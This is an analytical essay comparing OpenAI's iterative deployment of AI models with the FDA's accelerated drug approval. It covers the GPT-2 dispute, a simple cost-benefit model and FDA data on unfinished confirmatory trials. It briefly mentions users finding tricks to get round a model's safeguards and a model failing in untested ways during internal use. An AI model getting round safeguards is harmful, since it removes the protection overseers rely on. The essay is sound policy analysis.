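# Whether staged release of a risky technology produces institutional learning

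## The case for staged AI release and the drug approval bargain

Staged release means making a technology available in steps, to more users or in stronger versions, with time between steps to observe it. OpenAI releases AI models this way, calls the policy iterative deployment, and defends it as a safety measure. People use a model in ways that no tester thought of, the company sees what goes wrong, and the next model is supposed to be safer as a result.

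Drug regulators have made a similar bargain for much longer. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given some drugs for serious illnesses "accelerated approval", which allows their makers to sell them on early evidence on condition that they keep studying them. In both cases, the justification for early release depends on somebody later finding out what the early evidence missed and acting on it. The record of this covers more than thirty years for drugs, but it is short for AI, and much of it comes from the developers themselves.

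### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, makes the argument most plainly. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump. If progress works like that, developers can learn little about AGI from today's models, and can only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along it. In that case, a developer makes the next system safe by studying how the current one behaves in use, so that, in OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

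OpenAI gives three reasons for releasing in steps: the developer learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner. Adaptation and early benefits may be good reasons for staged release, but neither requires the developer to learn anything. A model could bring large benefits years early even if its developer learned nothing from releasing it. Schools and banks could adjust to the model while the developer repeated the same mistakes in the next version. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive emphasizes adaptation most (Altman, 2026). He writes that society has to contend with each level of AI capability in turn, which takes time, and that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy. The drug record can be used to test the claim about learning.

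OpenAI has made that claim for years. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that deployment had taught the company far more than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) made the point again about a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access. This is a better example than the general statement from 2022 because it identifies a decision that changed. However, it is the company's own account, and it describes an internal stage, before the public had the model.

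How well these lessons apply to the next system depends on how closely it resembles the current one. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

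### The quarrel over GPT-2

Nolan's article covered a dispute about the lessons of an earlier release. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and released it in steps over the following months. The 2025 statement attributes this to the old view, in which AGI comes as a sudden jump and weak systems call for outsized caution. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and rejected that reading. He wrote that the company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment, and that none of this depended on expecting a jump.

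Brundage worried about the burden of proof. If a company counts every precaution that turned out to be unnecessary as a mistake, the next person who raises a concern will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts on it. Without that evidence, the default is, in his words, to "just keep shipping". In an April 2026 essay, Altman still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he now says that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He thus partly concedes Brundage's argument, agreeing that the current policy began with GPT-2, but he does not answer the complaint about the burden of proof.

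In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now. He grants that the fears about GPT-2 look silly today, but says the point of going in steps was to test those fears while OpenAI could still turn the model off. He thinks the policy is good only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. OpenAI had allowed for something similar in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it said that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

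More facts about GPT-2 would probably not settle the dispute over its staged release. The model came out and no disaster followed. Critics can say the caution was wasted, and supporters can say the staged release worked. The outcome fits both views unless someone specified in advance what result would count against the policy. Drug regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s and dealt with it by writing down the question that had to be answered.

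### How accelerated approval came about

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the law requires it to show in "adequate and well-controlled" studies that the drug works. The FDA has generally read this as requiring at least two such studies. When the benefit being tested is longer life, these studies can take years because researchers have to wait for patients to die. Some AIDS activists called this taking "body counts", according to *Fast Track* (Messner, 2008), a history of the FDA's faster routes to approval.

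In October 1988 the advocacy group ACT UP protested at the FDA, demanding much faster access to promising AIDS drugs. A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the agency announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses on the results of Phase 2 trials, the mid-sized studies that normally precede the large final ones. The agency gave up little rigour at this point, because it still wanted a second study to replicate the Phase 2 result except in extraordinary circumstances, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA accelerated approval reg requires replication of Phase II findings* (1988).

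The larger step came with didanosine, or ddI, an AIDS drug that the FDA's outside advisers considered in July 1991. Patients badly needed an alternative to AZT, which many could not tolerate and which lost its effect over time. The maker's application combined twelve studies but included no randomised trial comparing patients who took ddI with a group followed over the same period. The main evidence that ddI worked was a change in patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. People with higher counts tended to live longer, but nobody knew whether raising the count with ddI would prolong their lives. The advisers were divided but voted in favour. The FDA asked for early CD4 results from a better trial still running, approved the drug in October 1991, and told the maker to expect immediate withdrawal if the finished trial did not confirm a benefit.

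The following April, the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, told the same advisers that their actions on ddI "were the model for this new regulation", as Messner quotes him. Kessler meant the proposed rule on accelerated approval, which the agency had published a few days earlier. The agency issued the final rule that December as *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992).

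### Surrogate measures

The rule relies on surrogate measures, which are laboratory results or physical signs that stand in for what matters to patients: how they feel, how they function and whether they survive. For AIDS drugs, the surrogate was the CD4 count. For cancer drugs, which have received most accelerated approvals, it has usually been tumour shrinkage, according to *Project Confirm*, the FDA's public account of how these cancer approvals turned out.

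The FDA accepts some surrogates, such as blood pressure, for ordinary approval because they have so much evidence behind them. Accelerated approval is for surrogates with less evidence, which are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a correlation with the patient's outcome is not enough, because changing the surrogate with a treatment has to predict a change in the outcome. The FDA's example in 1992 was pneumonia, in which fever accompanies the infection but lowering the fever does not cure it.

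In its 1992 rule, the FDA also cited a worse example as a reason for caution. Doctors had been giving the drugs flecainide and encainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed to precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, begun in 1987, compared survival directly. Its safety board stopped it early because more patients were dying on the drugs, even though the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended. The FDA described two ways in which a surrogate can mislead: the surrogate may have no causal connection to the outcome, or the drug may help less than expected while doing harm that only a large, long trial would detect.

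### The terms of the bargain

In return for early approval, the company takes on a postmarketing requirement, a legal duty to study the drug further after approval in a confirmatory trial. This trial must meet the same design standard as the trials behind an ordinary approval, and the FDA expected in 1992 that it would "usually" be under way when the drug was approved. The company and the agency agree on dates for finishing the trial and submitting the final report. Meanwhile, the label carries a notice to doctors that the approval rests on a surrogate endpoint and may continue only if the benefit is confirmed.

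The 1992 rule also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug's approval. On paper, a company could lose its approval this way if the confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit or if the company failed to carry out the trial with due diligence. The other grounds were misleading promotion, a breach of agreed restrictions on the drug's use, restrictions that proved too weak to keep patients safe, and any other evidence that the drug was unsafe or ineffective.

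The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to regular approval if it accepts the confirming evidence. The company can withdraw the approval voluntarily, or the FDA can withdraw it after a public hearing. The drug can also stay on the market unconfirmed, either because the confirmatory trial is late or because it failed and the approval continued anyway. The FDA calls approvals that survive a failed trial "dangling." It defends some of them on the grounds that patients still lack alternatives, that the trial's failure to show a benefit can be explained, and that another trial is in progress. Each approval covers one indication, meaning one use of the drug, so a drug can lose its approval for one cancer and keep it for another.

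A drug given accelerated approval stays on the market unless someone acts to remove it. One commenter on the draft rule proposed the name "conditional approval", and another complained that the rule let belief take the place of evidence. The FDA replied that the drugs would meet the ordinary legal standard, since well-controlled studies would have shown an effect, if only on a surrogate, and that the scheme was essentially about speeding up approval, not imposing conditions. The drugs therefore have full marketing approval from the first day, with no expiry date. The FDA lists built-in time limits among the features that distinguish some foreign versions of the programme from its own. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Program*, a short public summary, says only that after a failed trial the agency has procedures that "could lead to" removal.

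### What counts as learning

The follow-up chain from an early release to a correction has three steps: someone carries out a study, the study can detect the problem, and someone with the power to act does so. Institutional learning means that a finding made after release completes this chain and changes a decision about the product or a rule for later products. The change must also outlast the people who made it, because they have put it into a label, a regulation or a test that the next product must pass.

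Learning in this sense has three levels. At the shallowest, someone establishes a fact, as the investigators in the heart trial did when they found that the drugs raised the death rate. The other levels depend on this, but publishing a fact is not enough to protect anyone. At the second level, people use the fact to change a decision about the product. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model in 2026 is a small example. At the deepest level, they change the rules for products that do not exist yet. The FDA's demand for confirmation applied first to ddI and, fourteen months later, to every drug that took the same route. Congress changed the rules again in 2022, after a bitter dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm.

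The opposite is nominal follow-up, which someone has promised or even formally completed but which could not have changed any decision, or did not. A company might run its confirmatory trial on time but with too few patients to detect the benefit in question. An AI developer might log every reported misuse of a model and still ship the next one on the date it had already chosen. A dangling approval does not necessarily mean the follow-up was nominal, since the FDA may have reviewed the failed trial and decided, for stated reasons, to wait for another. A trial with good results is not nominal either if bad results would have affected a decision.

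Accelerated drug approval is a useful test of staged release because its terms and outcomes are on record. For each approval, the FDA and the company wrote down beforehand what remained unknown, which study would answer it and by what date. The outcomes are recorded most fully for cancer drugs, where Project Confirm lists the approvals that are still waiting, those with a verified benefit and those withdrawn. The drug case also favours learning about as much as any real case could, because the question is narrow, the company has a legal duty to answer it, and a regulator can withdraw the product. If follow-up often turned out to be nominal even under these conditions, a developer that sets its own questions and deadlines would need to explain why its follow-up would be better. A good record for drugs would show only that such follow-up can work when somebody has the power to insist on it.

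## When it pays to release first and study later

Releasing a new product early lets people have it sooner if it is good, but exposes them to it until somebody finds out and removes it if it is bad. A small model can help weigh the gain against the risk and show how much depends on the follow-up. The numbers below were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to check and are not estimates for any drug or AI system.

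### Comparing early release with waiting

Suppose a product is bad with probability p, and something better will replace it in L years. Each year on the market, it brings a benefit worth B if it is good and does harm worth H if it is bad. A study takes T years and detects a bad product with probability s.

If the company waits for the study, it gives up the first T years. A good product then brings B a year for the remaining L − T years. A bad product reaches the market only if the study misses the problem, which happens with probability 1 − s, and it then does harm for the same L − T years. Waiting is therefore worth

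(1 − p)B(L − T) − p(1 − s)H(L − T).

If the company releases at once, a good product brings B a year for all L years. A bad product lasts D years if someone removes it and L years if nobody does. With q as the probability of removal, early release is worth

(1 − p)BL − pH[qD + (1 − q)L].

Removal needs every step of the follow-up chain to work, so q = f × s × w. Here f is the probability that the company finishes the study, s is again the probability that the study detects the problem, and w is the probability that someone acts on the result. Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of early release gives the advantage of releasing early:

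(1 − p)BT − pH[qD + (1 − q)L − (1 − s)(L − T)].

The term (1 − p)BT is the gain from having a good product T years sooner. The expression in square brackets is the number of extra years a bad product stays on the market, which is the years it would last after an early release minus the years it would last, on average, if a study came first.

This assumes that no study leads to a good product being rejected by mistake, that a year of benefit counts the same whenever it comes, and that the number of users stays constant. It also assumes that a study costs the same and detects a bad product equally well before or after release. Equal detection is a reasonable assumption for drugs, given the standard that confirmatory trials must meet, but AI developers would dispute it for their models.

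### A worked example

Let p = 0.3, B = H = 1, T = 3, L = 15 and s = 0.9. Only T is close to a measured figure. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024) reports the FDA's figure that accelerated approval gave cancer drugs a median head start of 3.1 years.

With these numbers, having a good product three years sooner is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If the company waits, a bad product has a one in ten chance of going undetected and staying on the market for 12 years, an average of 1.2 years.

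Suppose the follow-up works as well as the study allows. The company always finishes the study, someone always acts on a bad result, and removal comes after three years, so f = w = 1, q = 0.9 and D = 3. A bad product then lasts 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 years on average, three years longer than if the company had waited. Multiplying by the 0.3 chance that the product is bad gives an expected loss of 0.9, and early release is better by 1.2.

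With weak follow-up, f = 0.7, w = 0.5 and D = 6. The chance of removal falls to 0.315, and a bad product lasts about 12.2 years on average. The expected cost rises to 3.3, which makes early release the worse choice by about 1.2. The table shows the effect of each weakness on its own.

| Follow-up | f | w | D | q | Advantage of early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as well as the study allows | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 | +1.2 |
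| Removal takes six years | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.90 | +0.4 |
| Three studies in ten never finish | 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 0.63 | +0.2 |
| Nobody acts on half the bad results | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.45 | −0.4 |
| All three weaknesses together | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.315 | −1.2 |

Because w and f enter the formula in the same way, an equal fall in either does equal damage. Failing to act looks worse than failing to finish only because w falls by more than f in the example.

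With these numbers, early release breaks even when q × (15 − D) = 6.8, where q is the chance of removal and D is the number of years removal takes. So q has to reach about 0.57 if removal takes three years and about 0.76 if it takes six. The study catches only nine bad products in ten, so q cannot exceed 0.9 even if the company always finishes the study and the regulator always acts. Early release would therefore be a net loss if removal took longer than about seven and a half years.

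The result also depends heavily on p. If only one product in ten were bad, early release would gain about 1.6 even with all three weaknesses. With no follow-up, it would still produce a net gain as long as fewer than about 18 percent of products were bad. We therefore can't conclude that a programme's follow-up worked just because the programme did more good than harm.

### Harm that removal cannot undo

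Some harm remains after a bad product is removed, such as deaths from a drug or a dangerous method that somebody has learned from a model. The calculation so far leaves this harm out. Let K be its size, and assume that it happens whenever a bad product reaches the market, however briefly. Early release then adds pK to the expected harm. Waiting adds only p(1 − s)K, because a bad product is released only if the study misses it. The advantage of early release therefore shrinks by the difference, p × s × K.

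This term does not contain f, w or D, so better follow-up does not reduce it. In the worked example the term equals 0.27K. If K exceeds about 4.4 years of ordinary harm, the term cancels the entire gain of 1.2 from early release with the best follow-up.

Releasing in stages can help if the irreversible harm grows with the number of users. If a company first gives a drug to a tenth of its eventual users, a fatal side effect will kill about a tenth as many people before the company stops supplying the drug as it would after a full release. Limiting the number of users helps much less if one malicious user is enough to do the damage.

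### Lessons for the next product

A company may also learn something from one product that improves its successor. Let V be the value of that lesson to the successor, and a the probability that early release produces the lesson in time for the company to use it. Early release then gains a further aV, even if no one withdraws the first product. A flawed model can stay in service for years while its developer fixes the flaw in the next one.

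The case for iterative deployment rests mainly on this term, because it does not depend on recalling today's models. An AI developer could therefore have a poor record of withdrawals and still be right about staged release. In the example with weak follow-up, lessons worth more than 1.2 on average would turn the loss into a gain. The drug bargain depends much more on q, because a failed trial of one cancer drug usually provides little evidence about whether an unrelated drug works.

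However, aV includes only lessons that waiting would not have provided, so a flaw that a longer test before release would have found does not count. The developer must also learn the lesson before releasing the successor, and then use it. If the successor comes out after one year and the problem takes three years to show, a is zero for that successor, though a later product might still benefit.

Releasing often gives a developer more chances to apply what it has learned, but less time to learn before each release. It suits problems that appear quickly, such as a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, which users may find within days. It is less suited to finding out whether pupils who rely on a model learn less over several years, because schools may be using several newer versions before anyone knows.

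### What economists disagree about

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that a company can test before release and that people go on learning about afterwards. Ideally, the company releases the product once there is enough confidence that it is good, and withdraws it if later evidence lowers that confidence far enough. But the company in the model earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so if left to itself it releases the product at once and never withdraws it.

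Regulators can make the company pay for damage, order withdrawals, or require approval before release. The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If others get little of the benefit, the company keeps testing doubtful products for too long, because it would enjoy the gains and escape the losses. Liability discourages this. If others get much of the benefit, as with drugs, the company has too little reason to test, so Henry and colleagues recommend dropping liability and setting lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal.

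That supports approving valuable drugs early, but the model leaves out much of what can go wrong afterwards. It assumes that information after release arrives at no direct cost, so the company never has a trial to pay for or put off, and that the regulator can withdraw the product once the evidence is bad enough. In the formula, f and w are therefore both 1. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that drugs on sale are hard to monitor, which prevents the FDA from ordering timely withdrawals.

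A regulator may even do better by promising in advance not to reopen its decision. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) works out when a regulator should make this promise for activities that are costly to undo and whose harm becomes clearer only once they have begun. A regulator that has made the promise can no longer count the chance of correcting a mistake later as a reason to approve early.

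Disagreement is sharpest over AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In their model, some industries will be unable to return to the old technology if a disaster happens. Each year without one makes a disaster seem slightly less likely, so the best policy is to start with the industries where damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

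In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology cannot switch back. By their updating rule, 20 quiet years would lower the chance only to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, but almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

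Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different result by changing the assumption about how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm equals the share of the economy that adopts in the first period. If everyone adopts then, the planner knows by the second period whether the technology is harmful.

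When adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours going faster. Suppose the harm is twice the benefit and the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 50 percent. With learning by doing, adoption is worthwhile up to about 66 percent, since the planner can drop the technology if it proves harmful. (The general threshold in Gans's 2024 draft has a sign error, but the underlying payoff gives this figure.) The result assumes that full adoption always exposes the harm and that the planner always acts on it.

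If adoption is irreversible and learning requires use, an optimistic planner, who would have adopted the technology anyway, slows down to avoid being stuck with a harmful one. A pessimistic planner, who would have refused it, may adopt a little to find out whether it is harmful. If learning can happen in the lab, the pessimist has no such reason to adopt, and the optimist still does better to delay. Irreversibility therefore explains part of the gap between Gans's conclusions and those of Acemoglu and Lensman, but the main cause is their different assumptions about whether learning requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it does not, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also concede in their conclusion that early adoption might teach something, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few industries.

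For drugs, lab learning better describes how researchers confirm a benefit. A randomised trial can test for the benefit whether or not the drug is on sale. Selling the drug may even hinder the trial, because patients who can buy it have less reason to join a study in which they might not receive it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that this is part of why the FDA now recommends having cancer trials under way at approval. Early approval mainly gives patients access to the drug sooner. Rare side effects, however, may appear only when large numbers of people use it.

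The case for learning by doing is stronger for AI. Gans points out that laboratory tests can reveal a product's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behaviour around it, as teachers and pupils do with generative AI. In the extreme case, a study before release would detect nothing and would only delay the release. Releasing the product in the worked example would then yield a gain of 1.2 even without follow-up, because its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

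But learning from use does not always require a full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release a system immediately or first test it in a sandbox, a restricted trial, and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The rarer a problem is, the less likely a small trial is to reveal it. A failure that affects one user in ten thousand will probably not appear among a thousand users, but should appear about a hundred times among a million.

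The choice of pace also matters because developers do not bear all the harm. Companies left to themselves move too early in both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Henry and colleagues' model. Gans models a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses, so his argument for speed does not show that a company would choose the right speed on its own.

### How much early access to drugs gained

Drug approvals offer good evidence that early access can be very valuable. Infectious diseases accounted for 65 percent of approvals in the first ten years of the FDA's accelerated approval programme, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Of the 52 approvals from that decade, 44 later converted to regular approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the programme with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a treatment for chronic myeloid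 leukaemia. They also cite a more recent example, the cancer immunotherapy pembrolizumab, which its maker, Merck, says reached patients about three years sooner because of the programme.

Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* summarises a 2024 study estimating the total gain from earlier access to cancer drugs. The company funded the study, and researchers led by Ágnes Benedict carried it out at the consultancy Evidera. For 69 treatments approved between 2006 and 2022 that had survival data available, they used trial results to model how much longer patients lived on each drug, and combined this with data on how many patients took it. They estimated that earlier access had gained about 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or roughly three and a half months per patient. Patterson and colleagues, who work at the industry-backed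 National Pharmaceutical Council, note that the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 under other assumptions. They take the result as evidence that the accelerated approval programme works as intended.

A later study without industry sponsorship found a smaller total gain. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, published in BMJ Medicine in December 2025, covered 90 indications approved from 2012 to 2020. It counted only patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of these patients had early access and gained about 76,000 years of life. That is about five months each, more than in the industry-funded study, so the smaller total does not mean the drugs helped each patient less. The BMJ Medicine study criticises the earlier estimate for leaving out 47 percent of eligible indications, using a proprietary database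 for patient numbers, and mixing randomised with non-randomised evidence.

The study's figure may be too high because the researchers counted any numerical gain in survival, even when it could have been chance, and did not subtract harm from side effects. It may also be too low, because they counted no gain for drugs without survival data and followed patients only to 2022. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, which is above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US assessors commonly treat as the limit for good value.

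Three of the 90 indications, two of them involving pembrolizumab, produced 68 percent of the life-years, while 41 produced none and four appeared to shorten lives. The formula does not capture this variation because it gives every good product the same B. A programme can approve many disappointing drugs and still produce a net benefit because a few are excellent.

It would do better still if the FDA could tell early which drugs those were. People whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed said a large effect on the surrogate measure was a sign that a drug would later convert or that its maker would withdraw it sooner. If they are right, the FDA might keep much of the gain while approving fewer drugs on weak early results.

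The time it takes to settle each case also matters. Among six breast cancer indications in the BMJ Medicine study, those that extended survival took an average of 16.3 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, while those that did not took 36.4 months. Most early use was therefore of drugs that did not lengthen patients' lives. About 31,000 breast cancer patients gained a total of about 1,650 years of life, an average of less than three weeks each.

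## Whether the promised studies were done

The first step in follow-up is for the company to finish the study it agreed to do. The FDA tracks every postmarketing requirement and publishes totals each year, which should make this the easiest step to check, but the totals support very different answers about whether companies finish their studies, depending on which studies one counts and how one interprets the FDA's labels for them.

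### How a requirement moves through the FDA's categories

Suppose a company wins accelerated approval for a cancer drug in January 2018. It agrees to enrol the first patient in its confirmatory trial within a year, finish the trial by mid-2022, and send the FDA a final report by the end of that year. The FDA will give this requirement a series of labels, which it defines in its annual *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. The fiscal 2024 edition reports the status of such requirements at the end of September 2024.

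During 2018 the trial is "pending", because no patient has enrolled and the agreed start date has not passed. The FDA counts pending studies as on schedule. This is fair to the company, which has broken no promise, but patients are already taking the drug and the trial that would show whether it helps them has not started. A company that negotiates a later start date also stays on schedule for longer.

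Many studies once had no start date, so they could not be counted as late. Pharmacy Times (2006) reported that 65 percent of 1,231 open studies of chemical drugs were pending, and that companies had agreed to most of these before the FDA set timelines. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to review its backlog, and the agency hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to check the files. According to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a web page that collects these reports, the agency had listed 63 percent of the backlog as pending, and the consultants cut that to 14 percent. Some of the studies labeled pending were already finished or late, so the share with a final report awaiting the FDA's verdict rose from 14 to 36 percent, and the share running late doubled to 15 percent.

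Once the first patient enrols, the trial is "ongoing" while it keeps to the timetable and "delayed" if it falls behind. The FDA measures delay against the original dates even when it has since agreed that the company needs more time, so this label can make a trial look worse than it is. When the FDA extends a deadline for a paediatric study, however, the new date replaces the old one and the study counts as on schedule again.

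When the company sends in its final report, the requirement is labeled "submitted", which also counts as on schedule. An off-schedule trial is therefore counted as on schedule once its report arrives, even if the report is two years late. A trial that the company stopped early is labeled "submitted" if the company has sent a final report and "terminated" if it has not.

The FDA closes a requirement by marking it "fulfilled" or "released". It marks a requirement fulfilled when it has the final report and has told the company in writing that it has met its obligation. The study doesn't need a good result, so this label doesn't show that the drug worked. The FDA marks a requirement released if the study is no longer feasible, would no longer provide useful information, or concerns an application that the company or the agency has withdrawn. A release can make sense, for example when the drug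 is no longer sold. But the FDA can also release a company because too few patients would join the trial, and the drug then stays on sale without an answer to the question the trial was meant to settle.

In fiscal 2024, the FDA closed 237 study requirements, about a third of them without the company having met the original requirement. Companies had fulfilled 156. The FDA released companies from 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the product was no longer available, and it replaced the other 19 with revised requirements.

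All these labels depend on what companies report. In fiscal 2024 the FDA expected annual status reports for 750 drug applications. It received 66 late and did not receive 101 (13 percent) during the year. When a report is missing, the agency classifies the study using the latest information it has, which may predate any problems with the study. Companies with an open confirmatory trial must now report about every six months.

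### Two readings of the 2024 figures

At the end of September 2024 companies had 1,636 open requirements, and the FDA counted 1,147 of them, or 70 percent, as on schedule. More than half of the studies on schedule, 616 of them, were pending. Companies had submitted final reports for only 185 of the open requirements, about 11 percent. In the trade press article *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, Eglovitch (2026) wrote that most manufacturers had met their requirements and that 70 percent of the open ones "were submitted on time", but the figures support neither statement.

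Excluding the pending studies leaves 1,020 that had started or should have. Of these, 531, or 52 percent, were on schedule. The 70 percent figure is also correct, but it measures the share of open requirements on which the company has not yet missed a date. The 52 percent figure is closer to what a patient would want to know, which is how often a study that should be producing evidence by now is on schedule.

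The table repeats the calculation for each kind of requirement, using the FDA's counts.

| Purpose of the study | Open | On schedule | Pending | On schedule, all open | On schedule, without pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 94 | 32 | 83% | 77% |
| Test the drug in children | 620 | 368 | 236 | 59% | 34% |
| Investigate a serious risk | 885 | 667 | 334 | 75% | 60% |
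| Confirm a drug approved on animal evidence | 18 | 18 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| All requirements | 1,636 | 1,147 | 616 | 70% | 52% |

The studies in the fourth row have a perfect score only because companies can't run them until there is an emergency, such as an epidemic or attack, so a study can remain pending and on schedule indefinitely. Paediatric studies have the worst record, although they are the ones whose deadlines the FDA can reset.

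Confirmatory trials do best of the three large groups, with 94 on schedule and 19 off schedule. Yet according to a study reported by HCPLive, companies finished most confirmatory trials after the agreed date or not at all. Both findings can be true because the FDA counts only trials open on a particular day, which understates how often trials run late. If a company reports three years late, its trial stops counting as delayed when the company submits the report, and drops out of the count once the FDA accepts it.

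Tracking all the requirements from one year is a better way to see how many were fulfilled. The FDA set 316 in fiscal 2018. Six to seven years later, companies had fulfilled 112 of them (35 percent) and were late on 75 (24 percent), and the FDA had released companies from 64 (20 percent). The other 65 were pending, ongoing or submitted. The FDA gives the 35 percent as an example of its statement that most requirements from the earlier years "were fulfilled", although 35 percent is not a majority.

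Companies had fulfilled 44 percent of the 2018 requirements, excluding those the FDA had released them from. Of the 140 still open, 54 percent were late. The FDA also reports that an average of 16 percent of all requirements set since fiscal 2018 were delayed, but the 252 from fiscal 2024 lower that average because nearly all of them were too new to have missed a deadline.

The same argument arose over the FDA's 2015 report. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, described a paper reporting that, of the studies dating from 2009 and 2010, companies had completed 54 percent after five to six years and had not started 20 percent. FDA officials replied that 88 percent of requirements were progressing on schedule. They objected that the paper mixed requirements with commitments, which are studies a company agrees to do without a legal duty, and that it ignored justified delays.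 Those objections to the 54 percent figure are reasonable, but the 88 percent figure doesn't show how many studies were completed, because a study can be on schedule for years without having produced anything.

The longest record of this kind comes from the 2007 backlog, which the FDA still reviews every year. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that the FDA's drug centre had closed 98 percent of 1,553 studies by the end of 2024. Companies had fulfilled 1,119, or 72 percent. The FDA had released companies from another 406, and 28 were still open after more than seventeen years, half of them officially delayed.

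Companies never fulfilled, or have yet to fulfil, 28 percent of the backlog. That is close to the three in ten studies that never finished in the previous section's worked example, though the match is partly luck. The backlog includes voluntary commitments and excludes studies finished before September 2007, so slow studies are probably overrepresented. Some companies were also released from studies after the drug was withdrawn, when an answer mattered less.

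Part of the delay was on the government's side. At the first review, the drug centre had not yet ruled on 565 final reports from studies that companies had finished. By the fifth review, it had reduced that backlog to 79.

### Audits of the confirmatory trials

Outside auditors have reviewed confirmatory trials since the 2000s. In *New Drug Approval* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first sixteen years of accelerated approval. The FDA had approved 90 applications by this route and required 144 confirmatory studies, of which it had closed 64 percent. The closed studies include both those that companies completed and those that the FDA no longer thought necessary or feasible.

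The auditors were more troubled by how little the FDA knew about the studies' progress. Its tracking database did not readily provide this information, so staff had to search electronic and paper files for it. The agency was not reviewing companies' annual reports promptly and did not treat monitoring the studies as a priority. It had never used its power to withdraw a drug quickly, even though one study requirement had gone unmet for nearly 13 years. The GAO recommended that the FDA specify the conditions under which it would use that power, but the FDA disagreed that this was necessary.

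In 1999, for example, the FDA gave accelerated approval to the painkiller celecoxib (Celebrex) for an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel. Pfizer kept the approval for this use for 12 years before the FDA asked the company to give it up because nobody had done the efficacy trials.

The next major audit followed the approval of Aduhelm in 2021. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Those 35 are a third of the unfinished cases but only 13 percent of all the approvals, most of which the FDA had settled long before. Four approvals had trials that were five to nearly twelve years late.

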